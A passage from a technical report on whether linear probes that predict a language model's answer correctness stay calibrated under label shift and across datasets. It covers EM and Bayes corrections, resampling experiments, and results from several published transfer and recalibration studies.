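The three-score probe shows why this can work. On the source, 42% of answers have a high score and are correct, and 6% have a high score and are wrong. If the base rate falls from 70% to 40%, correct answers become 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 times as common and wrong ones 0.6/0.3 = 2 times as common. The two shares become 24% and 12%, so two thirds of the high-scoring answers on the target should be correct. The probe gives them 0.875, an error of 0.208. Doing the same for the other scores, with grades only from the source, gives an ECE of 0.233, which is the true value under label shift.

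The estimate is reliable only if the label-shift assumption holds. In the example where wrong answers start to look confident, EM estimates the base rate as 0.85 when it is actually 0.40. The same calculation then gives an ECE of 0.12 for the uncorrected probe, when the true value is 0.33. After the EM correction, the estimated ECE is zero, but the true value is 0.45. Such an estimate can help someone choose a recalibration under label shift, but it isn't evidence that label shift has occurred.

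### EM on typed decision models

A typed decision model takes an input and a list of options from the caller, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. EM has to start from the class frequencies built into the model's outputs, but these are unknown because the model has no training data for the caller's task. Iqbal and colleagues instead started from the model's mean output on unlabelled development data, which they called the implicit prior.

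They mainly tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, on five datasets: requests to digital assistants (CLINC150 and HWU64), financial news labelled by sentiment (FPB), social media posts labelled for hate speech (HateXplain), and questions labelled by type (TREC-6). They drew 50 sets of class frequencies at α = 1 and used the same 50 in every comparison. Their ECE compares the probability of Jev's top option with how often that option is right, so, like a correctness probe's ECE, it measures how well a score predicts correctness.

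| Dataset | Jev's ECE before any shift | Change in ECE from EM after the shift, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.007 | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.0) |
| HWU64 | 0.036 | +0.1 (−0.3 to +0.5) |
| FPB | 0.095 | −2.7 (−3.7 to −1.6) |
| HateXplain | 0.279 | −1.8 (−2.7 to −0.8) |
| TREC-6 | 0.042 | −1.1 (−2.0 to −0.3) |

The improvements on FPB and HateXplain remained significant after Iqbal and colleagues adjusted for the 35 tests in their study, but the improvement on TREC-6 did not. EM changed Jev's ECE by at most 0.4 points on unshifted samples of FPB and HateXplain, so it seems to have corrected the shift rather than miscalibration that was already there.

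A separate set of 200 draws compares EM with the alternatives, again at α = 1:

| Jev's outputs | ECE on FPB | ECE on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.107 | 0.271 |
| EM with the implicit prior | 0.089 | 0.254 |
| EM with the true source frequencies as its prior | 0.172 | 0.352 |
| Oracle (the true new frequencies) | 0.063 | 0.183 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| Bias-corrected scaling, then EM | 0.038 | 0.071 |

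Even the oracle leaves an ECE of 0.183 on HateXplain, so most of Jev's error there does not come from the class frequencies. Recalibrating on labelled data removes much more of it. The labels came from development data with the old frequencies (775 examples for FPB and 1,921 for HateXplain), so this required no target labels. If a probe is poorly calibrated on its source data, it is probably best to fix that before adjusting for the new base rate.

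Starting EM from the true source frequencies makes Jev worse than no correction, as it did for the retina classifier. On FPB, Jev's mean output gives 41% to neutral news, while 59.5% of the development examples are neutral. EM adjusts for this bias as if it were a change in the class frequencies. Starting EM this way harmed Tev1-4B, one of the open models, much more, raising its ECE on FPB from 0.090 to 0.412. The same mistake is easy to make with a probe trained on balanced classes.

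The benefit of EM also varied widely between sets of class frequencies. Over 2,000 sets, EM reduced Jev's ECE by an average of 1.7 points on FPB and 2.0 on HateXplain, but the standard deviation was nearly 4 points on both. Some of that variation is noise from resampling, but EM probably made calibration worse in a substantial minority of cases. Jev also gives slightly different probabilities each time it gets the same input, which moved its ECE by up to 0.6 points on FPB and 1.1 on HateXplain between runs. The FPB result deserves a little less weight because the researchers had used FPB's test data in early checks of their code.

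Moderate shifts did surprisingly little harm on average. At α = 1, the average change in Jev's ECE over 200 shifts was between −1.0 and +1.4 points, depending on the dataset. Some shifts raise the frequency of classes that Jev handles well and others do the opposite, so their effects partly cancel in the average. But a user faces only one shift, and a single shift on HateXplain raised the error rate among accepted answers by as much as 22 points, with a cutoff that accepted the most confident 80% of development examples.

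These results don't transfer directly to correctness probes, because Iqbal and colleagues resampled by the true class of the input, not by whether the model was right. The model's accuracy still changes, but only because some classes are harder than others. Nimble-9B, another of the open models, classified 36% of neutral sentences in FPB correctly and about 96% of the rest. If the neutral share fell from 58% to 20%, its accuracy would rise from 61% to about 84%. But a smaller share of its correct answers would then be about neutral sentences, on which its confidence may differ, so label shift in the sentiment classes would not necessarily be label shift in correctness.

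### Running the experiment on a correctness probe

To test a correctness probe, the two classes to resample are correct and wrong answers. Suppose a researcher has fitted a probe and has 10,000 graded test answers, one per question, of which 66.4% are correct, the same rate as for Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA. A further 2,000 graded answers from the same source can supply the probe's mean output and error rates, and the data for Platt scaling. The experiment then has four steps:

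1. Choose target base rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 66.4% and 90%. The 66.4% samples are the unshifted control.
2. For each rate, draw 2,000 test answers without replacement, taking correct and wrong answers in the chosen proportions. The pool has 6,640 correct and 3,360 wrong answers, enough for every rate. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Score each sample with the raw probe, with EM before and after Platt scaling, with a correction based on BBSE, and with the oracle.
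4. Record the ECE, Brier score, AUROC and error in the estimated base rate, and report their spread as well as their averages.

AUROC should be the same at every base rate apart from sampling error, so a clear change would point to a mistake in the sampling. For the uncorrected probe, theory also predicts the ECE. With the discrimination slope of 0.53 implied by the Brier score of the probe for Ministral-3-8B, the predictions are:

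| Target base rate | Predicted ECE without correction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.08 |
| 66.4% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

Measured values should be slightly higher, because a finite sample inflates ECE and no real probe is perfectly calibrated. The oracle's results need the closest examination, because the bound on how much a correction can magnify source miscalibration is far looser at 10% than at 50%. A probe that seems well calibrated at 66.4% may therefore still have a sizeable ECE after a correct adjustment to 10%.

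A second experiment changes the training data instead. The researcher trains one probe on 3,000 answers of which 10% are correct, another on 3,000 of which 30% are correct, and so on up to 90%, then tests them all on the same untouched test set. If the base rate affects only the intercept, the probes should give nearly the same scores after the Bayes correction adjusts them to the test set's base rate. Any remaining differences must come from the weights. These differences are likely to be largest for the probes at 10% and 90%, which learn one of the classes from only 300 examples. The researcher therefore needs several random draws at each base rate to distinguish a consistent effect from noise.

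### What resampling cannot test

All of these experiments guarantee that label shift holds, which is the assumption a user most needs to check. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results "an optimistic case for prior correction". Lipton and colleagues add that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly if an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the labels, although label shift may still be a good approximation. For a correctness probe, the language model's knowledge of a fact is probably such a variable.

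The three-score probe would pass a resampling test perfectly, but EM would still fail in a domain where wrong answers look confident. Resampling the source cannot detect this failure, because the source contains no answers from the new domain. Resampling can still show whether the probe is calibrated well enough for EM, whether the samples are large enough, and whether the code works. A correction that fails under resampling is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere.

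A researcher can make the test somewhat harder within the same dataset by drawing two samples with a base rate of 40%, one by discarding correct answers at random and the other by keeping more questions about obscure subjects. Only the first is certain to be label shift. If the oracle correction works on the first sample but fails on the second, the probe's scores for correct answers, wrong answers or both depend on how obscure the subject is, and a new domain with more obscure questions would probably cause the same failure.

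## Studies that move a probe to another dataset

Resampling guarantees label shift, but moving a probe to a second dataset does not, so transfer studies can show whether the label-shift assumption holds in practice. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), trained language models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated on them. According to Xi and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that probes on frozen models generalized poorly, and trained a separate model of correctness instead. Such failures could come from a new base rate or from activations that no longer mean the same thing. Distinguishing these causes requires measuring accuracy, AUROC and calibration error for the same probe on several datasets.

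Yang and colleagues distinguish between moving a probe within a domain, such as from one set of factual questions to another, and moving it across domains, such as from facts to mathematics. The distinction matters a great deal for the probe that Xi and colleagues tested.

### From trivia to other facts

Xi and colleagues fitted their Qwen3-14B probe to TriviaQA answers and chose its layer and penalty using only TriviaQA data. They then applied it unchanged to 1,000 questions from each of three other factual datasets, with ten sampled answers per question, and to the mathematics problems in MATH-500.

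| Dataset | Share correct | AUROC | Measured ECE | ECE predicted under label shift | Ceiling under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (source) | 72.9% | 0.95 | 0.015 | – | – |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.91 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.83 | 0.078 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.075 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 0.86 | 0.398 | 0.09 | 0.215 |

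The last two columns are this report's calculations, made by applying the label-shift formula, ECE = |π′ − π| × (1 − s), to the figures Xi and colleagues published. The probe's Brier score on TriviaQA is 0.081, which implies a discrimination slope s of 0.59. The ceiling is the ECE the formula gives when s = 0. The predictions assume that the probe is calibrated on TriviaQA (nearly true), that correct and wrong answers each have the same distribution of scores as on TriviaQA, and that the samples are large enough to ignore chance.

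On all three factual datasets, the measured error is smaller than predicted. Relative to the prediction, it is smallest on EntityQuestions, where the probe is as well calibrated as on TriviaQA even though the model's accuracy is 46 points lower. The Bayes correction would make calibration much worse on EntityQuestions, lowering a score of 0.80 to 0.35 although close to 80% of the answers with that score are correct.

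The probe stays calibrated because its mean score moves with the share of correct answers. The mean score can't differ from that share by more than the ECE, so on EntityQuestions it must lie between 0.25 and 0.28, at least 97% of the way from the old base rate to the new one. Under label shift, it would have moved only 59% of the way, to 0.46. By the same reasoning, it moved at least 89% of the way on SimpleQA-Verified and at least 73% on NQ-open.

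For this to happen, the scores within each class must have changed. If the probe is calibrated on both datasets, we can also calculate the mean score of each class from its Brier scores. By this calculation, wrong answers average 0.30 on TriviaQA but 0.13 on EntityQuestions, and correct answers average 0.89 and 0.64. Label shift would leave both averages and AUROC unchanged, but AUROC falls on every new dataset. EntityQuestions is much closer to the covariate-shift example, in which the frequency of each score changes but the probability that an answer with that score is correct stays the same.

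The excellent result on EntityQuestions is partly luck. Xi and colleagues identified 40 versions of the probe, differing in layer, readout and penalty, whose Brier scores on TriviaQA validation data were within 0.005 of the best. The worst ECE among these was 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.132 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.164 on NQ-open. The first two are still well below the label-shift predictions, but the third is above, so the NQ-open result is weak evidence either way.

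The pattern is similar for Ministral-3-8B, whose TriviaQA probe has a slope of 0.53. The probe's ECE is 0.043 on EntityQuestions, where the formula predicts 0.22, and 0.106 on NQ-open, where the formula predicts 0.14. On SimpleQA-Verified, two closely related probes have ECEs of 0.127 and 0.146, about half the predicted 0.28.

Other measures of confidence do not follow the base rate in this way. Xi and colleagues took the confidence that Qwen3-14B states in words and rescaled it on TriviaQA with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses the order of the scores. They also fitted a logistic regression to surface features such as the length of the reasoning and the number of hesitations. Both were reasonably well calibrated on TriviaQA, with ECEs of 0.013 and 0.042. The next table averages over the other three factual datasets:

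| Source of the score | Average ECE predicted under label shift | Average ECE measured |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Surface features | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The predictions for the last two rows are approximate, partly because some answers have no readable stated confidence. The label-shift formula still works fairly well for both rows, but it works badly for the probe. The activations seem to contain information about the difficulty of the new questions that is missing from the wording and length of the answers.

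The probe does worse on SimpleQA-Verified than its ECE suggests. The average squared gap between score and accuracy is 0.019, or a root-mean-square gap of 0.14. This is almost twice the ECE, so a minority of answers must have much larger gaps than the rest. The probe's Brier score is 0.076, which is worse than the 0.062 it would get by always predicting 6.6%, the share of answers that are correct.

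Training a probe on similar questions may not help much on SimpleQA-Verified. Yang and colleagues trained one for the smaller Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA and tested it on SimpleQA-Verified. Its Brier score, measured against the model's success rate on each question, was 0.031, slightly worse than the 0.027 for the model's stated confidence after isotonic regression. Weak performance on this dataset may have more to do with its questions than with moving the probe from trivia.

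### When the error exceeds the ceiling

The base rate alone cannot explain the probe's ECE of 0.398 on MATH-500. Xi and colleagues attribute the error to the base rate, since they fitted the probability scale where accuracy was 73% and applied it where accuracy was 94%. But under label shift, the ECE of a calibrated probe can't exceed the change in base rate, which is 0.215 here.

The probe's mean score fell from about 0.73 on TriviaQA to somewhere between 0.55 and 0.66 on the new dataset, although the model was more accurate there. The range follows from the ECE. Only 5.6% of the scored answers are wrong, so scores that are too high can contribute at most 0.056 to the ECE, and the rest must come from scores that are too low.

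This would cause a large error in the EM correction. EM's first estimate of the new base rate is the mean score, which is at most 0.66, and each later round would lower the estimate further. The corrected scores would therefore be even further below the true accuracy of 94%. Someone who knew that accuracy could apply the Bayes correction directly, which would add 1.8 to every log-odds and raise a score of 0.60 to 0.90. The scores would probably still be too low, because this correction is exactly right under label shift, where the mean score before correction would be 0.86 rather than at most 0.66.

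The probe still ranks the mathematics answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86. One possible explanation is that some of its weights detect whether a fact is familiar. Derivations might lack the features that signal familiarity whether or not their answers are right, which would lower all the scores by a similar amount and leave most of the ranking intact. Xi and colleagues do not test this. Their MATH-500 result also covers only the 70% of answers with a readable stated confidence, and they claim calibration only for factual questions.

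The ECE also exceeded the ceiling in a case where the base rate changed much less. Xi and colleagues trained another probe for Qwen3-14B on 40 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, that mainly test knowledge. On new MMLU questions, the model was right 83.7% of the time and the probe had an ECE of 0.030. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question instead of four, accuracy was 80.6% and the ECE rose to 0.089. The base rate fell by only 3 points, so label shift can't account for the result, even if we add the probe's existing error of 0.030 to the ceiling.

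The number of answer options is a likely cause. A blind guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 10% of the time with ten. If the model's activations when it guesses look the same on both datasets, a score that was calibrated on MMLU will be too high on MMLU-Pro. This would be a form of concept shift.

### Why scores can follow accuracy without help

The probe is much better at identifying which questions the model can answer than at ranking several attempts at one question. This difference helps explain its success on factual questions. Ordinary AUROC combines both abilities in one score.

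Xi and colleagues measured ranking within a question using the questions that Qwen3-14B answered correctly in some of its ten attempts and wrongly in others. On TriviaQA, 266 of the 1,000 questions met this condition. The probe's AUROC within them was 0.74, compared with 0.95 over all answers. Across the four factual datasets combined, counting how often each answer appeared among the ten attempts did about as well as the probe (0.64 against 0.65).

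Whether the model knows the answer is also what changes most between the factual datasets. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers to every question and counted the questions for which at least one was correct. The remaining questions are ones the model essentially cannot answer:

| Dataset | Never correct in 32 attempts | Approximate share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 45% |
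| NQ-open | 31% | 54% |
| EntityQuestions | 55% | 75% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 75% | 81% |

The last column divides the first by the share of wrong answers on each dataset. More than half of the wrong answers on TriviaQA are to questions the model sometimes gets right, while three quarters of those on EntityQuestions are to questions it never gets right. If the probe gives low scores to questions the model never gets right, whichever dataset they come from, the average score of a wrong answer will fall, as it did from 0.30 to 0.13. The mean score then falls further than label shift predicts, without anyone adjusting the intercept.

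This account also fits NQ-open, where the wrong answers are more like those on TriviaQA and the probe's error is closer to the label-shift prediction. With only four datasets, though, the match could be a coincidence.

The mechanism can't work when the model is confidently wrong. On MMLU, Xi and colleagues presented each question with its options in four orders. The probe's mean score was 0.91 when Qwen3-14B usually chose the same correct option in every order. The mean score was still 0.67 when the model usually chose the same wrong option in every order, although only 4% of these answers were correct, all from attempts that departed from the usual choice. The mean score was 0.71 on training questions that the model never answered correctly.

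These are real cases of the misconceptions in the earlier three-score example. A dataset with many of them could have a low base rate and high scores, and neither the raw probe nor EM would detect the problem. In Xi and colleagues' factual datasets, most of the fall in accuracy evidently came from questions that the probe identified as unknown, but this might not hold for other datasets.

### From logic puzzles to mathematics

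The results of Zhang and colleagues are more mixed. They moved each of their probes for intermediate answers among three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and the much harder AIME) and the logic puzzles of KnowLogic. Probes trained on KnowLogic make the largest jump in base rate when they move to the easier mathematics datasets:

| Model | Correct on KnowLogic | Correct on GSM8K / MATH | AUROC on GSM8K / MATH | ECE on GSM8K / MATH |
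|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21% | 64% / 68% | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42% | 76% / 80% | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57% | 84% / 84% | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44% | 71% / 77% | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58% | 84% / 83% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.10 / 0.13 |

The percentages of correct answers come from each dataset's training answers, so they only approximate the base rates in the tests. For the smallest model, the base rate changes by 43 to 48 points, and the ECE equals most of that change. For the 7B model, the base rate changes by 34 to 38 points, but the ECE is only 0.07 and 0.10.

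On their own dataset, the two probes have similar errors, 0.09 for the 1.5B model and 0.06 for the 7B model. (These values come from Zhang and colleagues' main results, because the appendix repeats one set of values for every model, apparently by mistake.) The loss weights explain a little of the difference after the move. They gave the 1.5B model's probe an effective prior of 23% and the 7B model's probe one of 47%, which is closer to the base rates in mathematics. But that still leaves the 7B probe with a gap of about 30 points, three to four times its ECE.

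How well the probe ranks answers on the new dataset, measured by AUROC, is a better guide to its ECE. The ECE is between 0.07 and 0.13 where AUROC is at least 0.81, between 0.17 and 0.19 where AUROC is 0.74 to 0.77, and at least 0.34 where AUROC is 0.73 or lower. This is roughly what one would expect if scores that separate correct from wrong answers well also depend less on the original dataset's base rate. However, these are ten results from five models, and a model that is better at mathematics may differ from a weaker one in many other ways.

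When Zhang and colleagues moved the 1.5B model's GSM8K probe to KnowLogic, its AUROC was only 0.62, but its ECE was 0.08. Moving the KnowLogic probe to GSM8K changed the base rate by about the same amount but gave an ECE of 0.36. The GSM8K probe's scores therefore fell by about the right amount on average, even though they barely separated correct from incorrect answers on KnowLogic.

This may mean that the activations encode how difficult logic puzzles are for this model. It may also be a coincidence, since a probe's average score on unfamiliar activations will sometimes be close to the model's actual accuracy. Across the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, moving a probe from GSM8K to KnowLogic gave ECEs from 0.06 to 0.29. Someone with a single model and no graded answers would have little basis for predicting where in that range their probe would fall.

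AIME needs separate treatment because its test problems are newer than its training problems, which makes the share correct in training a poor guide to the test. The accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report for the probes trained on AIME imply rough test shares, which can then be compared with the effective priors of the KnowLogic probes:

| Model | Effective prior of the KnowLogic probe | Approximate share correct in the AIME test | Gap | ECE on AIME |
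|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47% | 31% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41% | 12% | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 50% | 42% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 47% | 53% | 0.05 | 0.22 |

In the first three rows, the ECE is close to the full gap, as if the probes had kept their old average score. The last row doesn't fit this pattern, but it is based on only 104 answers to 25 problems. Small samples inflate ECE, so the other rows are also less exact than they look.

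The 1.5B model's probe had an ECE of only 0.05 on AIME because the model gets most AIME problems wrong, just as it gets most logic puzzles wrong. The same probe had an ECE of about 0.35 on the easier mathematics datasets, so its low ECE on AIME is not good evidence that it transfers.

Moving probes from the easier mathematics datasets to AIME gives intermediate results. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the GSM8K and MATH probes have effective priors of 75% and 67%, while about 12% of its AIME answers are correct. The probes' Brier scores on their original datasets suggest slopes of roughly 0.2, so the formula predicts ECEs of about 0.5 and 0.4, but the measured values are 0.25 and 0.28. The scores fall on the harder problems by more than label shift predicts, but by much less than good calibration would require.

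### Probes for models that judge

Some language models are used as judges to pick the better of two responses, and a probe can predict whether the verdict is right. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes on 4,000 such verdicts, half about objective correctness and half about human preferences. They fitted a linear function rather than a logistic regression, minimizing the Brier score, and clipped its outputs to between 0 and 1.

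The objective half covered science, mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. The judge based on Qwen 32B was right 67% of the time on coding and 96% on mathematics, but its probe had an ECE of 0.04 or lower on both. Across six judges and all five categories, the ECE ranged from 0.017 to 0.077. A probe with a single intercept can apparently stay well calibrated on tasks with very different base rates.

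However, all five categories were in the training data. A probe could stay calibrated on mathematics by recognizing mathematics questions and giving them higher scores, without distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones. That would not help on a new kind of task, so these results are weaker evidence of robustness than those of Xi and colleagues, who trained on one dataset and tested on others.

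Radharapu and colleagues also tested two datasets outside the training data. On RewardBench, the judges were more accurate than on the training data, and for most judges the probe did worse than the confidence the judge stated in words. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and suggest that this may be desirable where mistakes have serious consequences.

A simpler explanation is that the probes' confidence still partly reflected the base rate in their training data. The fine-tuned Llama 8B judge was right about 60% of the time on average across the training categories and 84% of the time on RewardBench, where its probe had an ECE of 0.19. Across the six judges, the ECE ranged from about 30% to 85% of the change in accuracy and never exceeded the label-shift ceiling. If the base rate is the cause, the same probes would be overconfident on a dataset where the judges did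 much worse, so it would be unwise to rely on them to err on the side of caution.

A comparison of loss functions gave a similar result. With Llama 70B as the judge, a probe trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, had an ECE of about 0.16 on the training tasks and 0.065 on RewardBench. A probe trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.037 on the training tasks and 0.120 on RewardBench. The cross-entropy probe's scores were probably too high on the training tasks, which brought them closer to the higher rate of correct answers on RewardBench, an easier dataset. A low ECE on a new dataset can therefore come from two errors that cancel.

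On the other new dataset, JudgeBench, the change in base rate was usually smaller, but calibration was not always better. The fine-tuned Llama 8B judge was right 55% of the time, only about 5 points less than in training. Its probe still had an ECE of 0.135, most of which the change in base rate cannot explain.

### What changes along with the base rate

None of these studies isolates the effect of the base rate, because the topic, difficulty and format change at the same time. KnowLogic is a multiple-choice dataset on which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B writes an average of 1,070 tokens per intermediate answer, compared with 379 on GSM8K, which has no answer options. When a probe fails to transfer between the two, any of these differences could be responsible. Comparing the 1.5B and 7B models on the same datasets doesn't isolate the base rate either, because the models' activations and the probes'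 effective priors also differ.

A probe moved to another dataset can be poorly calibrated even when the base rate hardly changes. For the five R1-Distill models, the shares of correct answers on GSM8K and MATH differ by at most 6 percentage points, and moving a probe between them in either direction gives ECEs of 0.03 to 0.10. For the sixth model, QwQ-32B, the probes' accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 80% of its GSM8K answers and 83% of its MATH answers were correct. But when Zhang and colleagues moved its MATH probe to GSM8K, the ECE was 0.22 and AUROC fell to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

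EntityQuestions shows the reverse, a large change in base rate with no loss of calibration. The probe stayed calibrated here, where a change in questions lowered the accuracy, but it would lose calibration if the accuracy changed while the kinds of correct and wrong answers stayed the same. For example, discarding wrong answers from EntityQuestions at random until 73% of the rest were correct, as on TriviaQA, would produce label shift by construction. The probe starts out calibrated on this dataset, with a slope of about 0.50, and its ECE would rise from 0.014 to about 0.23.

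A more direct test of label shift would compare the probe's scores for correct answers on the source and target datasets, and do the same for wrong answers. Reporting the mean score of each class alongside AUROC and ECE would often be enough to reject the assumption. These means would also help show whether the probe still separates correct answers from wrong ones, or whether its average score is close to the target accuracy only by chance.

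## Trials of repairs on a new domain

When a probe's scores are wrong on a new domain, the available repairs differ in how much they can change. A new intercept shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. Platt scaling can also stretch or compress them, and isotonic regression can fit any curve that keeps the scores in order. Retraining on a mixture of domains changes the probe's weights on the activations. Researchers have tried all of these, though often on probes that predict something other than whether a language model's own answer is correct.

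### One probe across ten languages

Paganelli and colleagues gave models the same mathematics problems in different languages, which changed the base rate of correct answers. They took 3,000 English problems from MATH, translated them into nine other languages with DeepL, and sampled five answers to every version from each of eight model configurations. Qwen3-4B was right 71.6% of the time in English, 63.0% in Chinese, 32.2% in Telugu and 14.5% in Swahili.

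Their probes are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. Each one predicts the share of the five answers that are correct, and the researchers clip any output below 0 or above 1. They kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. For Qwen3-4B, they compared three ways of training, with these averages over the nine languages other than English:

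| Training problems | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 in English | 0.729 | 0.213 | 0.125 |
| 210 in each of the ten languages | 0.741 | 0.190 | 0.043 |
| 2,100 in the language of the test | 0.758 | 0.183 | 0.031 |

The English probe ranks answers almost as well as probes trained in each language, but its ECE is four times as high. Success rates in the other languages average 21 percentage points below the English rate. The Brier scores of the same-language probes imply a discrimination slope of about 0.19. If the English probe has a similar slope, label shift would produce an average ECE of 0.17. The measured ECE is 0.125, so the mean score probably fell by more than it would under label shift, but not by enough to match the new success rates.

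The other models show that the drop in the base rate is a poor guide to the size of the error:

| Model | Correct in English | Correct in other languages (mean) | ECE, English probe | ECE, mixed-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28% | 13% | 0.116 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51% | 31% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 58% | 0.118 | 0.037 |
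| Qwen3.5-4B | 92% | 73% | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 80% | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 90% | 73% | 0.053 | 0.033 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 93% | 85% | 0.078 | 0.030 |

gpt-oss-20b's accuracy falls more than twice as far at its low reasoning setting as at its high one, but the ECE is smaller at the low setting. At the high setting, the ECE is slightly above the average accuracy drop of 0.073, which is the most that label shift could cause. Sampling noise explains part of the excess, since even same-language probes have an ECE of about 0.03. But the English probe's AUROC at this setting is only 0.60, compared with 0.69 for same-language probes, so the activations must have changed in other ways too.

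### Why one rescaling could not fit every language

Paganelli and colleagues also tested how much of the damage a rescaling could undo in a router. The router reads each question with Qwen3-4B and uses a separate probe on its activations for each of the eight models to predict whether that model will succeed. It then picks the model with the highest predicted success after subtracting a penalty for cost. For each English-trained probe, the researchers fitted one Platt scaling to graded answers from the nine other languages combined.

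The rescaling reduced ECE from 0.125 to 0.099 for the probe that predicts Qwen3-4B's success, whereas training on mixed languages gave 0.043. Averaged over the eight probes, ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.084, compared with 0.040 for mixed training. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rescaling raised ECE slightly, from 0.133 to 0.141.

A shared rescaling gives the same output for the same score in every language, but the correct output depends on the language. Under label shift from English, a score of 0.70 for Qwen3-4B should become 0.61 in Chinese and 0.14 in Swahili. If equal numbers of Chinese and Swahili answers had this score, the best single replacement would be about 0.37, which is 0.24 too low for Chinese and 0.24 too high for Swahili.

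Platt scaling makes the mean output equal to the share of correct answers in the data used to fit it, which is about 50% for the nine languages together. If every language then had the same mean score, the average ECE would be at least 0.12, because the languages' success rates differ from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points. The measured average is not much lower, at 0.099, which suggests that the English probe's scores only weakly reflect which of the other languages are harder, although errors within each language also contribute to the ECE.

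Paganelli and colleagues' reliability diagrams for each language support this explanation. The same predicted value corresponds to different success frequencies in different languages, and the researchers warn that errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in an average. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains that, in general, recalibration can correct how a score is interpreted but can't restore information about the input that the score has lost. Here that information includes the language of the question.

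A user normally knows the language, so an alternative is to fit a separate intercept for each language. Paganelli and colleagues did not test this. Grading 50 answers per language, or 450 across the nine languages, would estimate each success rate with a standard error of at most 0.07. Their mixed-language probe used 1,050 grades per language, from five answers to each of 210 problems.

Mixed training can have a similar effect without language labels. If the language can be decoded from the activations, a linear probe can learn weights that raise or lower all the scores in that language, which amounts to a separate intercept. Apart from clipping effects, this would not change the ranking within each language. AUROC within languages rose from 0.729 to 0.741, so mixed training must also have improved the probe in other ways. But all ten test languages were in the training data, so the result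 does not show how well the probe would work in a new language.

The rescaling was more useful for routing than its effect on ECE suggests. With the cost penalty that gave the most correct answers on validation data, the English-trained router succeeded on 80.8% of the test questions, the rescaled router on 85.0%, and the mixed-language router on 86.6%. Always choosing gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning gave 85.9%. Compared with that policy, the rescaled router cost 10.8% less and the mixed-language router 13.0% less. Across all the cost penalties tested, rescaling closed 26% of the gap between the English-trained and mixed-language routers (95% interval 10% to 39%).

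One likely reason for the benefit is that each model's probe was rescaled separately, which makes scores more comparable between models even if they are all still wrong in Swahili. The largest correction was for gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning, whose ECE fell from 0.189 to 0.061.

### Moving a cutoff with eight videos

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, tested a much smaller repair on a different kind of probe. Their probe uses the activations of a model that processes video to predict whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question, rather than whether the answer will be correct. The base rate is therefore the share of video windows that contain the evidence, but moving the probe to a new dataset poses the same problem.

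A probe trained on 3,059 windows, 68.8% of which contained the evidence, was applied unchanged to the benchmark OVO-Bench, where 13.1% of windows did. Its AUROC there was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. But its scores were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.81. It gave 99.3% of the windows a score above 0.5, so only 13.8% of its decisions were right.

Ben-Ami and colleagues attribute the gain from their repair entirely to the base rate, but a change in base rate cannot explain an ECE of 0.81. Label shift could produce an ECE of at most 0.56, the size of the change in base rate. It would also have lowered the mean score, which instead rose to 0.94, from roughly 0.69 if the probe was calibrated on its source. New footage or different prompts might have shifted the activations in a direction that raises the probe's score.

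The Bayes correction would not have repaired these scores, even with the new base rate known. It would lower a score of 0.94 only to about 0.5, whereas the share of windows with evidence is 0.13. The intercept has to move much further than the base rate implies, and estimating how far requires labelled examples from the new dataset.

The researchers left the probe's weights alone and refitted only the intercept on eight randomly chosen videos from the new dataset, repeating this 200 times. They list the resulting accuracy for four tests:

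| Test | Windows with evidence | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy with the new intercept | Accuracy with the best possible cutoff | Accuracy of always answering "no evidence yet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
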